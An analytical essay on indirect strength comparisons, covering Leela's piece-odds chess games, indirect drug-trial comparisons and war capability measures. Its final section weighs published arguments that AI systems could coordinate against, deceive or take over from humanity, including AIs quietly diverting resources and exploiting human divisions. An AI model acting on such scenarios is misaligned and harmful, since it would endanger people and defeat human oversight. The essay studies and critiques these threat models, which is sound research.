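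We can try to convert this into a lead in games without a handicap. If a knight is worth 1,000 points to a player rated 2600, Leela's strength is 3600, or 820 points above the champion. If it is worth 800, the lead is 620. The chain from Bonn to Stockfish gave leads between 312 and 890 points, so the handicap results agree with it but hardly narrow the range. The handicap results also depend on Kaufman's break-even estimate of 2600, for which Jerusalem supplied only two games, both of which Leela won.

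### How many pieces are left

titotal won by trading pieces, and Leela does well by refusing to. Kaufman gives the same arithmetic from the other side: it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. With many pieces on the board, a player who is ahead has to get a long series of complicated decisions right.

The Jerusalem games show how hard it was to beat Leela, even with a starting advantage. Nobody won with accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess with Stockfish 17.1, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Most of the losers made no obvious blunder. Their small errors reduced their lead until one serious mistake made the game close, and Leela then outplayed them.

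Material counts can therefore mislead. Kaufman argues that the usual piece values apply to endgames. In the starting position, he values a knight at 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. On these values, an extra rook at the start is worth little more than an extra knight, which is consistent with how little the larger handicap helped Nakamura.

### Two readings of the same games

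titotal offered the experiment as evidence that resources can beat intelligence. People often argue that nobody can expect to beat a much better player, whatever the details, and apply this to humanity and AI. But an amateur can beat Stockfish with an extra queen, so the details do matter. In chess, a large enough handicap must exist, since a lone king can't checkmate anyone however good the player is.

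The Leela results suggest instead that people underestimate how large the handicap has to be. A player rated 1100 easily beat Stockfish when it had no queen, but a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against the Leela program built for that handicap. Some of that difference comes from the clock, but much of it comes from the program. titotal's games set only a lower limit on what a machine can overcome without a queen, because nobody had yet tried to build a program for the task.

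Defenders of the first reading can reply that slow games matter most, and that the best players would probably still beat Leela in those with an extra knight. Every starting position in these matches is presumably lost against perfect play, so Leela needs its opponents to make mistakes. Graham Laight wrote in the *Queen for Knight* thread that such programs can't even draw unless a human blunders. This is true, but it doesn't help the humans much, because strong players made enough mistakes in Jerusalem with an hour and a half on the clock. A master could have avoided most of them.

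Blass expects players who break even at some handicap to learn and do better in a rematch. Xiong's recovery after his first day fits this. So do the games of Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a self-described street player who drew five of 14 blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook. In some of the draws, he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition.

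The programs have improved too. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early post, put the queen-for-knight program at about 2250 on Lichess for games of moderate length. By March 2026, Kaufman rated it at about 2800 for blitz. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because faster games favor the program, but the best humans improved far less in the same period.

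I don't think either side's evidence settles how much skill can make up for fewer resources in general, because the amount varies even within chess. A reader who replied to titotal pointed out that in many strategy games, designers give the computer far more resources than the player, and good players still win. They can overcome such a large handicap because the computer uses its resources badly.

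Chess also leaves out much of what happens in other conflicts. Both players see the whole board, take turns and follow fixed rules, and neither can recruit the other's pieces or invent new ones. titotal thinks that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favor the more intelligent side, but that its disadvantage in resources could also be much greater than being down a queen. We can't infer from chess how these differences would balance.

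Another difference is that Leela learned to play without a queen by practicing in hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitated human players, where losing had no consequences. An agent that had to win its first contest against an unfamiliar opponent might play more like Stockfish did against titotal, making sound moves that didn't give its opponent difficult problems.

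## How indirect predictions have fared in medicine and in war

Outside games, people seldom have long records of contests to build ratings from, but they still make indirect comparisons. Researchers in medicine and in the study of war have checked many of the resulting predictions against what happened.

Companies usually test a new drug against a placebo or an older treatment and seldom against its newest rivals, so doctors often have to choose between drugs that no trial has compared. *Trends in NICE technology appraisals of non-small cell lung cancer drugs* looked at 30 decisions by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. In 22 of them, the evidence included an indirect comparison.

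### Comparing two drugs through a third treatment

Suppose one trial tests drug A against a placebo, and another tests drug C against a placebo.

| Trial | Recovered on the drug | Recovered on the placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Drug C | 40% | 25% | 2.0 |

The recovery rates of 60% and 40% don't show that A is better, because the patients in A's trial were more likely to recover anyway. Half of those given the placebo did. Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues warned against comparing the two drug groups directly in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). Each trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, which makes its two groups alike, but nothing ensures that the patients in one trial are like those in the other.

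Their alternative is the *adjusted indirect comparison*, which first measures each drug against the placebo in its own trial. The usual measure is the odds ratio, meaning the odds of recovery on the drug divided by the odds on the placebo. Then

log odds ratio, A against C = log odds ratio, A against placebo − log odds ratio, C against placebo

In the example this is 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.29, an odds ratio of 0.75, so C now looks better than A. Rating models do the same sum along a chain, and here the placebo is the shared opponent. The variances also add, so with 200 patients in each of the four groups, the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.34, and these trials couldn't show which drug is better. The method is still in use, and *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* (2026) describes it among the options for assessing new drugs in the EU.

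The patients in the two trials can differ in how they would have fared anyway, but not in how they respond to treatment, as Higgins, Jackson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*. Suppose that A and C are the same pill under two names, and that it triples the odds of recovery in mild cases and does nothing in severe ones. If A's trial enrolled only mild cases and C's only severe ones, the indirect comparison would put the odds of recovery three times as high with A as with C, even though they are the same pill.

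The shared treatment also has to be the same in both trials, which is doubtful if, for example, one trial gave it at a higher dose. Detecting either problem takes evidence beyond the two trials' results, such as a trial of A against C.

A third condition, which *The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* (2025) examines, is that the measure of effect must be transitive, so that if A does better than B and B does better than C, A also does better than C. Some trials report how often a patient on one treatment does better than a patient on another, and *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (2026) shows that this measure can produce cycles. Suppose three patients on drug A live for 2, 4 and 9 years, three on B for 1, 6 and 8, and three on C for 3, 5 and 7. If we compare every patient on one drug with every patient on another, A does better than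 B in five of the nine pairings, B does better than C in five, and C does better than A in five.

Odds ratios can't form such a cycle within a single group of patients. Each drug has its own odds of recovery in that group, and these normally don't depend on what other patients are taking, so the log odds ratios add up. If a direct and an indirect comparison disagree, the cause must be chance, a flaw in the trials, or a difference between the trials in patients or treatment. Players, by contrast, respond to each other, so the log odds can fail to add up even when every game is played under identical conditions. Medicine is therefore an easier test for indirect comparison than most contests.

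### How often the direct trials disagreed

Bucher and colleagues tried their method on two treatments that prevent a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favor of the first treatment. Direct trials also favored it, but with a risk ratio of only 0.64. The indirect comparison may well have exaggerated the first treatment's advantage, but part of the difference arises because a risk ratio always lies closer to 1 than the odds ratio from the same data, and chance could explain the rest (p = 0.11).

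In *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) examined how often the two kinds of comparison disagree. They collected 112 sets of trials, covering 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients, in which two treatments could be compared both directly and through a third. They calculated the indirect comparisons themselves because most of the reviews that supplied the trials had not made any. In 16 sets (14%), the direct and indirect results differed by more than chance alone would produce 5% of the time. If every indirect comparison had been valid, we would expect a difference that large in only about 5% of sets.

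Conflicts were more common when there were few trials and when the outcome was a matter of judgment, such as how a patient felt. Small trials are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and judgments leave more room for bias. So some of the conflicts probably came from unreliable trials rather than from combining reliable ones. We also can't tell from a conflict which side is wrong, since the direct trials can be biased too.

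Song and colleagues found little sign that indirect comparisons are biased in one direction. In the 65 sets that compared a newer or more intense treatment with an older or milder one, the direct and indirect odds ratios differed by about 10% on average, which chance could explain.

The direct comparisons found a statistically significant winner in 39 of the 112 sets. The indirect comparisons found the same winner in 13 of these, and in one set they gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Most of the others were simply too imprecise. For the same number of patients, a direct trial is four times as precise, because splitting the patients between two trials doubles the variance of each result and subtracting one result from the other doubles it again. (In chess, a chain can be the more precise of the two when the players are very unequal.)

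Ten years later, Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) ran a larger check in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, testing 201 published networks of trials, each with at least four treatments. Again, 14% of networks showed a conflict at the threshold where chance alone would produce one in 5%, and 20% did at the threshold where chance would produce one in 10%.

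The true share of inconsistent networks is higher if the test misses many conflicts. Veroniki and colleagues estimate that it is 12% if the test detects 80% of inconsistent networks, and 20% if it detects half. The same arithmetic would give 45% if the test detected only a quarter. They admit that it is hard to tell whether conflicts are rare, or common and mostly undetectable.

Averaging indirect estimates can also hide disagreement between them. *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta-Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which the direct estimate of an effect is 2 and two indirect routes give different estimates that average exactly 2. A test that pools the routes first does not detect the disagreement.

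Researchers have tried to identify unreliable chains in advance by scoring how similar the trials in each chain are. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) found in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* that these scores poorly predicted the gap between direct and indirect results, so even people who know the trials well can't reliably tell which chains to distrust.

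Indirect comparisons of two drugs have a respectable record on the whole and are usually worth having. But that record comes from randomized trials, mostly linked by one intermediate step, of drugs that seldom differ enormously. It supports using a chain of comparisons to guess which of two treatments is better. It gives much less support to claims about how much better, and a claim of dominance depends on the size of the difference.

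### Counting soldiers and steel

Any two countries fight rarely, and they change a great deal between wars, so a rating based on results would soon be out of date. Scholars of war mostly compare resources instead. The standard measure is the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online guide to conflict research, it combines a country's share of the world total in six things:

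- military spending
- military personnel
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- total population
- urban population

The *capability ratio* is one country's score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. In 1904 Russia's score was 0.11, more than twice Japan's. Russia's capability ratio against Japan was therefore above 0.67, but Japan won the war.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. It did barely better than random guessing. They then trained a combination of machine-learning methods on past disputes to estimate the chance of winning from the separate components. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the ratio.

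A score ten times as good as the ratio may still be only a modest improvement on guessing. If the ratio removed 2% of the error that guessing makes, the score would remove 20%. But both measures use the same data, so much of the ratio's failure must come from its formula. The ratio gives steel and soldiers equal weight in every pair of countries and every decade, while a learned score can weight them differently or give one more weight when another is scarce.

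A formula can't account for factors missing from its data. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, point out that the standard index ignores nuclear weapons, and that comparing totals assumes each side will mobilize its whole economy. They examine three wars in which the side with far greater measured power lost or stalled. Japan could use its forces in East Asia more effectively than Russia could. The United States couldn't finish off the Taliban inside Pakistan without endangering other interests, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with poor readiness, low morale and obsolete doctrine. Steinback and Childs chose these wars because they were upsets, so the cases illustrate how a resource count can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

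### From resources to a chance of winning

Economists often turn resources into a probability with the *contest success function*, which the American economist Gordon Tullock made popular. If A commits resources *x* and B commits *y*, then

A's chance of winning = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m* sets how decisive an advantage in resources is. When *m* is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its resources. When *m* is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total resources. When *m* is very large, the side with more resources nearly always wins, even if its advantage is slight. Anyone who reads the capability ratio as a chance of winning is using this function with an *m* of 1.

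If we divide A's chance by B's, the denominators cancel and the odds are (*x* / *y*)^*m*. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds that A beats B = *m* log *x* − *m* log *y*

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with *m* times the logarithm of a side's resources as that side's strength. We no longer need a record of either side's contests, which makes the function attractive for opponents who have never fought anyone. But it keeps the model's assumption that log-odds add up, so it can't represent a game with many cycles, such as Blotto.

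The table shows what *m* does to an advantage of 3 to 1.

| *m* | Odds with three times the resources | Chance of winning | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 2.5 to 1 |

The same advantage in resources can mean losing one contest in four or one in 244, depending on *m*. Without a value for *m*, we can identify the favorite by counting resources, if nothing else differs, but we can't tell whether the favorite would dominate. People who argue from resources rarely give a value for *m*, and for most kinds of contest nobody knows it.

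Estimating *m* requires results from contests between sides whose resources we know. Suppose sides with three times the resources of their opponents won 80 of 100 fights. Then *m* would be about 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.71. For a side with 30 times the resources, the interval for the odds of winning would run from 16 to 1 up to about 330 to 1, even if *m* were the same for large advantages as for small ones.

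We also have to decide what to count. Armies have long planned with rules of thumb about force ratios, but The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) found no proof that the values in the US Army's manual are valid. It is unclear whether the manual's ratios refer to soldiers, firepower or overall combat power, which matters because an army might have three times as many soldiers as its enemy but half the firepower.

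The 3-to-1 rule has the same problem. The Dupuy Institute (2009) found three versions of it that concern casualties. A 1958 US Army manual put losses in inverse proportion to combat power, so an attacker with five times the power would suffer a fifth of the enemy's losses. In a 1992 version by RAND, an American research organization, an attacker with a 3-to-1 advantage loses the same fraction of its force as a defender in prepared positions. If losing equal fractions means an even fight, good defenses in effect triple the defender's resources, and the attacker's chance of winning at 3 to 1 is 50% whatever *m* is.

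### The wars that did not happen

Even with a perfect count of resources, the record of past wars would still be a problem, because countries choose whom to fight. The political scientist Erik Gartzke explains why this matters in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), building on work by James Fearon. War harms both sides, so if they agreed on how it would end, both would do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. The settlement would already reflect whatever both sides knew about their strength, so wars come mainly from what they don't know.

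Gartzke compares this with a poker game in which each player always holds the same cards. Everyone would soon learn who had the best hand, and players sure to lose would stop betting.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. In each of 100 pairs of countries, one side has three times the other's resources. In 80 pairs, both sides can see that the larger would win 99% of the time, and the smaller gives in without a fight. In the other 20, the smaller side has better generals or a mountainous border, which makes the chances even, and they fight. If all 100 pairs fought, the larger side would win about 89 of the wars, giving an *m* of about 1.9. But it wins only half of the 20 wars that take place. A historian who knew about the resources but not the generals or the mountains would conclude that a 3-to-1 advantage makes no difference and that *m* is 0.

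Resources may therefore matter a great deal despite Carroll and Kenkel's result for the capability ratio. A strong country's advantage may be so large and visible that weak countries seldom let a dispute with it get that far. Selection can't fully explain the result, though, because the machine-learned score predicted outcomes much better from the same data. Many of the disputes also involved only threats or shows of force, which countries may risk even when they would expect to lose a war.

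The evidence that countries avoid lopsided fights is weaker than the theory. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzes pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and finds that unequal pairs were less likely to have a confrontation. A second version of the analysis finds that the stronger a country was relative to the other, the more likely it was to start a confrontation. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, but they could both be true if unequal pairs fight less often and the stronger side usually starts the fights that do occur. In either version, the effect on the chance of conflict is tiny. Carroll and Kenkel redid an earlier study with their own score and found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, so a large imbalance evidently doesn't keep the peace if the stronger side has enough to gain.

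The theory also allows for exceptions. A country may attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger and can't trust any promise about the future, though Gartzke thinks such wars are rare. Leaders also misjudge their chances. Lopsided wars occur, but we can't assume they resemble the ones that countries avoided.

Chess has a similar problem, because world champions stopped playing serious matches against programs soon after they began to lose. Most recorded matches therefore come from years when either side might have won.

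Selection does less harm when someone other than the contestants decides who meets whom. The first round of a large open tournament usually pairs the top half of the field with the bottom half, so amateurs who enter have to play masters even if they expect to lose. Such pairings help explain why Sonas could find thousands of lopsided games. Drug trials assign treatments at random. Nobody assigns countries to wars, so anyone who fits a model to past wars also needs a theory of why other possible wars didn't happen, and the record of past wars provides little evidence for testing that theory.

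## Arguments that AI would defeat humanity, and the inference each one makes

No AI system has fought humanity, so any forecast of who would win is an indirect comparison. Forecasters also disagree about who the two sides are, which makes their arguments hard to compare.

### Who is playing, and what counts as losing

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gives the clearest definition of defeat, which is that all of us could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) cou​nts a takeover by influence and control as well as by force.

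Critics often imagine a different contest. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, imagine people with AI helpers of their own. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, imagines a single AI that starts with almost nothing.

| Writer | AI side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence, or many copies of a genius-level AI | Everyone |
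| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs acting together | Everyone, with few AIs they can rely on |
| Amodei | 50 million AI geniuses | All other countries |
| Barak and Edelman | An AI with long-term goals | People with AI tools that have only short-term goals |
| Hoel | One superintelligence | Everyone |

We can compare the arguments by applying them to the same contest, between all the AI systems that work together against people and all people, with their weapons, their tools and whatever AI systems still work for them. People lose if the AI side kills, enslaves or forcibly contains all of them. A stalemate is enough to avoid losing, so people don't have to destroy the AI.

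The claims also differ in strength. Karnofsky says that AI *could* win, and a one-in-ten chance would be enough to justify his worry. Amodei gives AI "a fairly good shot" at winning, and only Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it would dominate humanity.

Whether AI would win a conflict is a separate question from whether it would start one. Karnofsky postpones the second question, and Amodei considers it more important. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, shows how easily people combine the two questions. It traces, through 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers, one pessimistic argument in which AI becomes far more capable than humans, its goals leave no place for them, and it therefore displaces them. The middle step concerns motive, and without it the argument would show only that AI could displace them.

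A stronger side may have reasons not to attack. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that bad goals and a vast difference in strength don't guarantee catastrophe. It starts with a superintelligence that people can punish, then removes their ability to punish it, then its rivals, and finally its long-term stake in humanity's future. This argument is about what AI would do, so it doesn't help us work out who would win.

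### The winner is predictable though the moves are not

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Stockfish that Yudkowsky made about Kasparov in 2008, and extend it to an AI that steers the real world. They argue that as the AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

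In a footnote, they explain how both can be true in chess. The rules determine where every line of play leads, but nobody can work out all the consequences. A better player knows more of them, so when it makes a move that surprises us, we should suspect it has seen something we missed.

However, our confidence in Stockfish comes from a long chain of results between people and programs. No such chain connects people to AI in war or politics, and results in one game don't provide a rating in another. Nobody expects calculators to take over the world, even though, as Barak and Edelman point out, a $10 calculator can do sums that no person could match.

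Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they assume the AI is better than people at steering the world, and use chess to illustrate what follows from that rather than carrying over a chess rating. This makes the inference safe, but only because the assumption contains most of the conclusion, since an AI that steers the world better than all of humanity combined will win. The other arguments have to establish whether a future AI would be that much better.

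Skill may also count for less outside chess. Stockfish has the complete rules of the game, so it can find good moves by calculation alone. Hoel objects that in the real world, nobody can solve a problem through intelligence without enough data about it. Barak and Edelman add that the advantage of a better thinker shrinks as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a day several months away.

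Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that raw mental ability is not the key to long-term strategy. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future mayors about 0.6. Doctors, whose decisions usually have shorter horizons, had scored about 1.2. If raw mental ability were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

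I find the weather example more convincing than the test scores. Medical schools choose students largely by exam results, while voters and company boards don't, so the scores may mostly reflect how people get these jobs. They also can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

One reader of the two essays pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. Another pointed out that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. A thermostat works this way, and an AI with enough spare resources might too.

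### One domain after another

A second argument extrapolates from AI's progress. Machines have overtaken the best people at arithmetic, chess, Go and much else, so we should expect them to overtake us in a conflict that draws on every ability. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew now left almost all their coding to it. He thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continues.

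There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. *The Problem* notes that an AI can sometimes be given ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains can't grow like that, because babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal.

This argument infers that AI would win in a domain where nobody has tested it from its success in the domains it has mastered. The inference is only as strong as the similarity between them, and the domains AI mastered first had clear scores and made practice easy. Barak and Edelman explain why this matters for an AI that learns by trial and error and finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The AI then gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it has almost no successes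 to learn from. A chess program can return to any position and try another move, which an AI can't do in a war.

Barak and Edelman wrote in the GPT-3 era. The length of tasks that AI can complete has since grown very quickly, so this obstacle has turned out to be less serious than their argument suggests. But the longest tasks in METR's figures still have checkable answers, and nobody has comparable figures for diplomacy or war.

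Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny that any such trend can reach general intelligence. They say human intelligence arises from a complex system that is *non-ergodic*, meaning you can't use averages over many cases to predict what will happen along one particular path. Their simplest example is a bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. On average your money grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses nearly all their money.

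A model trained on past data depends on the future resembling that data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never stays the same long enough for anyone to build an adequate model of it, however fast computers become. They also doubt the benchmark scores that people cite against them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

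The criticism of benchmarks is fair, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't prove their thesis. But the thesis proves too much, because the same reasoning would imply that Stockfish needs a model of Gukesh's mind to beat him. An AI doesn't need a complete model of the human mind to defeat people. It needs models that are good enough to act on, and that reach that standard sooner or more often than ours do. The leading models' rapid progress on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence against the claim that machines can't handle anything absent from their training.

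A better objection is that AI could be ahead of humans without being far ahead. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe, and the design of forks can hardly be improved. But she expects more room in competitive tasks, where any improvement helps as long as the opponent hasn't matched it, and a conflict with humanity would be a competitive task.

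### The opponent also has computers

Nearly all the evidence of AI overtaking people comes from comparisons with people working alone. Barak and Edelman argue that this is the wrong comparison, because by the time a dangerous AI exists, people will have powerful AI tools too. It would have to defeat people who use AI systems to write software, design proteins and look for security flaws.

Chess shows how much access to the same AI could matter. Stockfish would easily beat Gukesh, but if Gukesh could consult another copy of Stockfish, most of their games would probably be draws, even if he contributed nothing himself. Barak and Edelman recall that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament with such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer helps.

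Their case therefore depends on tools with only short-term goals being about as powerful as an AI that makes its own long-term plans, not on people staying useful. They offer two reasons to expect this. First, checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so a person or a simple program could verify much of what a cleverer system proposes. Second, researchers might be able to extract the useful parts of a dangerous AI and run them without its goals.

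Grace agrees that "human level" is a moving target. An AI artist that would have seemed astonishingly fast in 2015 might have been barely faster than a person with image software in late 2022. She also lists advantages that an independent AI would keep over a person using AI tools. Some of its abilities may not be available as separate tools, it can fit every step to its final goal, and it avoids the time a person loses passing work back and forth. That lost time could be decisive in a cyberattack that takes minutes, though it matters little in a research project that takes a year.

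### Numbers instead of genius

Karnofsky's argument doesn't need AI to be smarter than people at all. He supposes that the first AI able to do any remote job as well as a human takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

That is about 300 million years of work, which 300 million copies could do in one year. By his count, the copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

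Later estimates vary widely. *Counting AGIs* (2024) reviews several and shows that they all divide the available computing power by what one copy needs. Tom Davidson used this method to estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated 7 million for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as a day's work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, GPT-5's daily output matches that of about 80 million people. Counting the text GPT-5 needs to finish a day's worth of software tasks instead gives a range of 2.4 to 24 million.

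| Estimate | Copies or workers | Speed | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | 300 million | Human | Any remote job |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | 7 million | Already included | Only tasks AI could then do |
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human | Superintelligent |
| Amodei, for about 2027 | 50 million | 10 times human | Beyond any Nobel Prize winner |

The third row comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assigns these copies only 6% of a leading company's computing power. The fourth is a round number that Amodei asks readers to imagine. Such figures can go out of date quickly, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year.

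Inferring a winner from a headcount requires something like economists' contest success function, which converts each side's resources into its odds of winning. Karnofsky writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. Taken literally, his starting figure for the number of AIs makes people the favorites, because he puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion. If each AI counts as one person and the odds equal the ratio of the two sides' numbers (an exponent of 1), AI is a 17-to-1 underdog. His conclusion therefore depends on AI's later growth or on people being much less united than the AI copies, which are both plausible but don't follow from the headcount.

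Grace doubts that the copies would get to keep what they produce. If they work for companies, the companies receive the income and decide what to do with it. The AIs' resources are then only the part of their work that they can divert to their own ends without anyone noticing.

The obvious reply to Karnofsky is that other AIs would be on our side. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its relative power. North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated. He thinks a hostile superintelligence could likewise be contained as long as friendly ones had more computing power. Plenty of computing power may be available for them, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably not used for frontier AI, though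 the top labs' share may grow.

Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or countries does not help if their AIs coordinate against people. A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the AIs coordinate. It assumes 300 million AIs and 5 billion people, keeps the exponent at 1, and has each AI do the work of one, 100 or 1,000 people.

| Work per AI | AI side's odds if all AIs join it | Odds if one in ten joins and the rest help people |
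|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1 to 17 | 1 to 176 |
| 100 people | 6 to 1 | 1 to 11 |
| 1,000 people | 60 to 1 | 1 to 9 |

As AIs become more capable, people's own efforts matter less, and the odds that hostile AIs win approach the ratio of hostile AIs to friendly ones. If one in ten is hostile, those odds can never exceed 1 to 9, however capable AI becomes. If all are hostile, the odds have no upper limit. Barak accepts that we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. He and Karnofsky disagree mainly about how the AIs would divide between hostile and friendly, which measuring the AIs' ability can't settle.

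The calculation assumes that attack and defense are equally easy. Barak suspects that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, because killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. On the other hand, people have to survive every attempt, because they would not get another chance after a defeat.

### Apes and conquistadors

Other arguments rely on precedent. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports Yudkowsky and Soares' view that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would take our place. A dominant species can harm others without being hostile to them. For example, orangutans are losing their forests to people who mostly wish them no harm.

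The argument from apes treats humans' dominance over them as evidence that AI would dominate humans. It assumes that intelligence decided the first contest and would decide the second. Grace disputes the first assumption. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people discovered and passed on, and from living among people who can coordinate. Barak and Edelman similarly note that humanity gained most of its wealth and knowledge with the same brains that our hunter-gatherer ancestors had.

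If Grace is right, an AI slightly smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the great mathematician John von Neumann on the team. But her correction may not help people much, because AI systems can read much of what humanity has written, and she guesses that they would be better than us at absorbing information and coordinating. An AI society could then have the advantage that she thinks separated us from the apes.

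She also offers counterexamples. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and the high-IQ society Mensa isn't a major force in the world. The gnat example is a poor test because elephants gain nothing by ruling gnats. The human examples are better, but they cover a narrow range of ability and involve people whose societies have laws against taking what they want.

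Colonial conquest is a closer precedent in one respect, because both sides were human and could plan. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. He had steel, guns, horses and many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population. So a small force can defeat a much larger society by exploiting its divisions, which is one of the methods Karnofsky expects AI to use. The case doesn't show what greater intelligence can do, because the conquest can be explained without assuming that the Spaniards were smarter.

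We also remember successful conquests more readily than failed ones. Ethiopia destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896, even though Italy was far more industrialized. To estimate a success rate from such cases, we would have to count the failures too and decide which of them resemble a conflict with AI.

### Everything people can do, and more

The last and most abstract argument is that an AI that can do everything people can do, and more, can't do worse than they would, because it can always copy them. Amodei reasons along these lines. People have feared that countries such as Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might take over the world, so he thinks the same must be possible for a much smarter "AI country". Karnofsky similarly asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He argues that if they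 would worry us, AIs with the same skills should too.

The argument is valid when we state it carefully. For any starting position *p* and any fixed opponent,

best result AI can get from *p* ≥ best result people could get from *p*

The two sides of this inequality start from the same position, so copying the opponent's best strategy guarantees an average result of at least half, as in a game between equals. Dominance means winning nearly always, and the rest of that advantage would have to come from the "and more". The argument gives no estimate of how much more there is.

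Being able to do everything an opponent can do guarantees even less when the two sides start unequal. Stockfish can play every move that an amateur can, but an amateur with an extra queen usually beats it. Its ability only ensures that, when it starts without a queen, it does at least as well as the amateur would from the same position. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union started with land, armies and factories, and neither took over the world, so an AI that did at least as well as they did could still lose.

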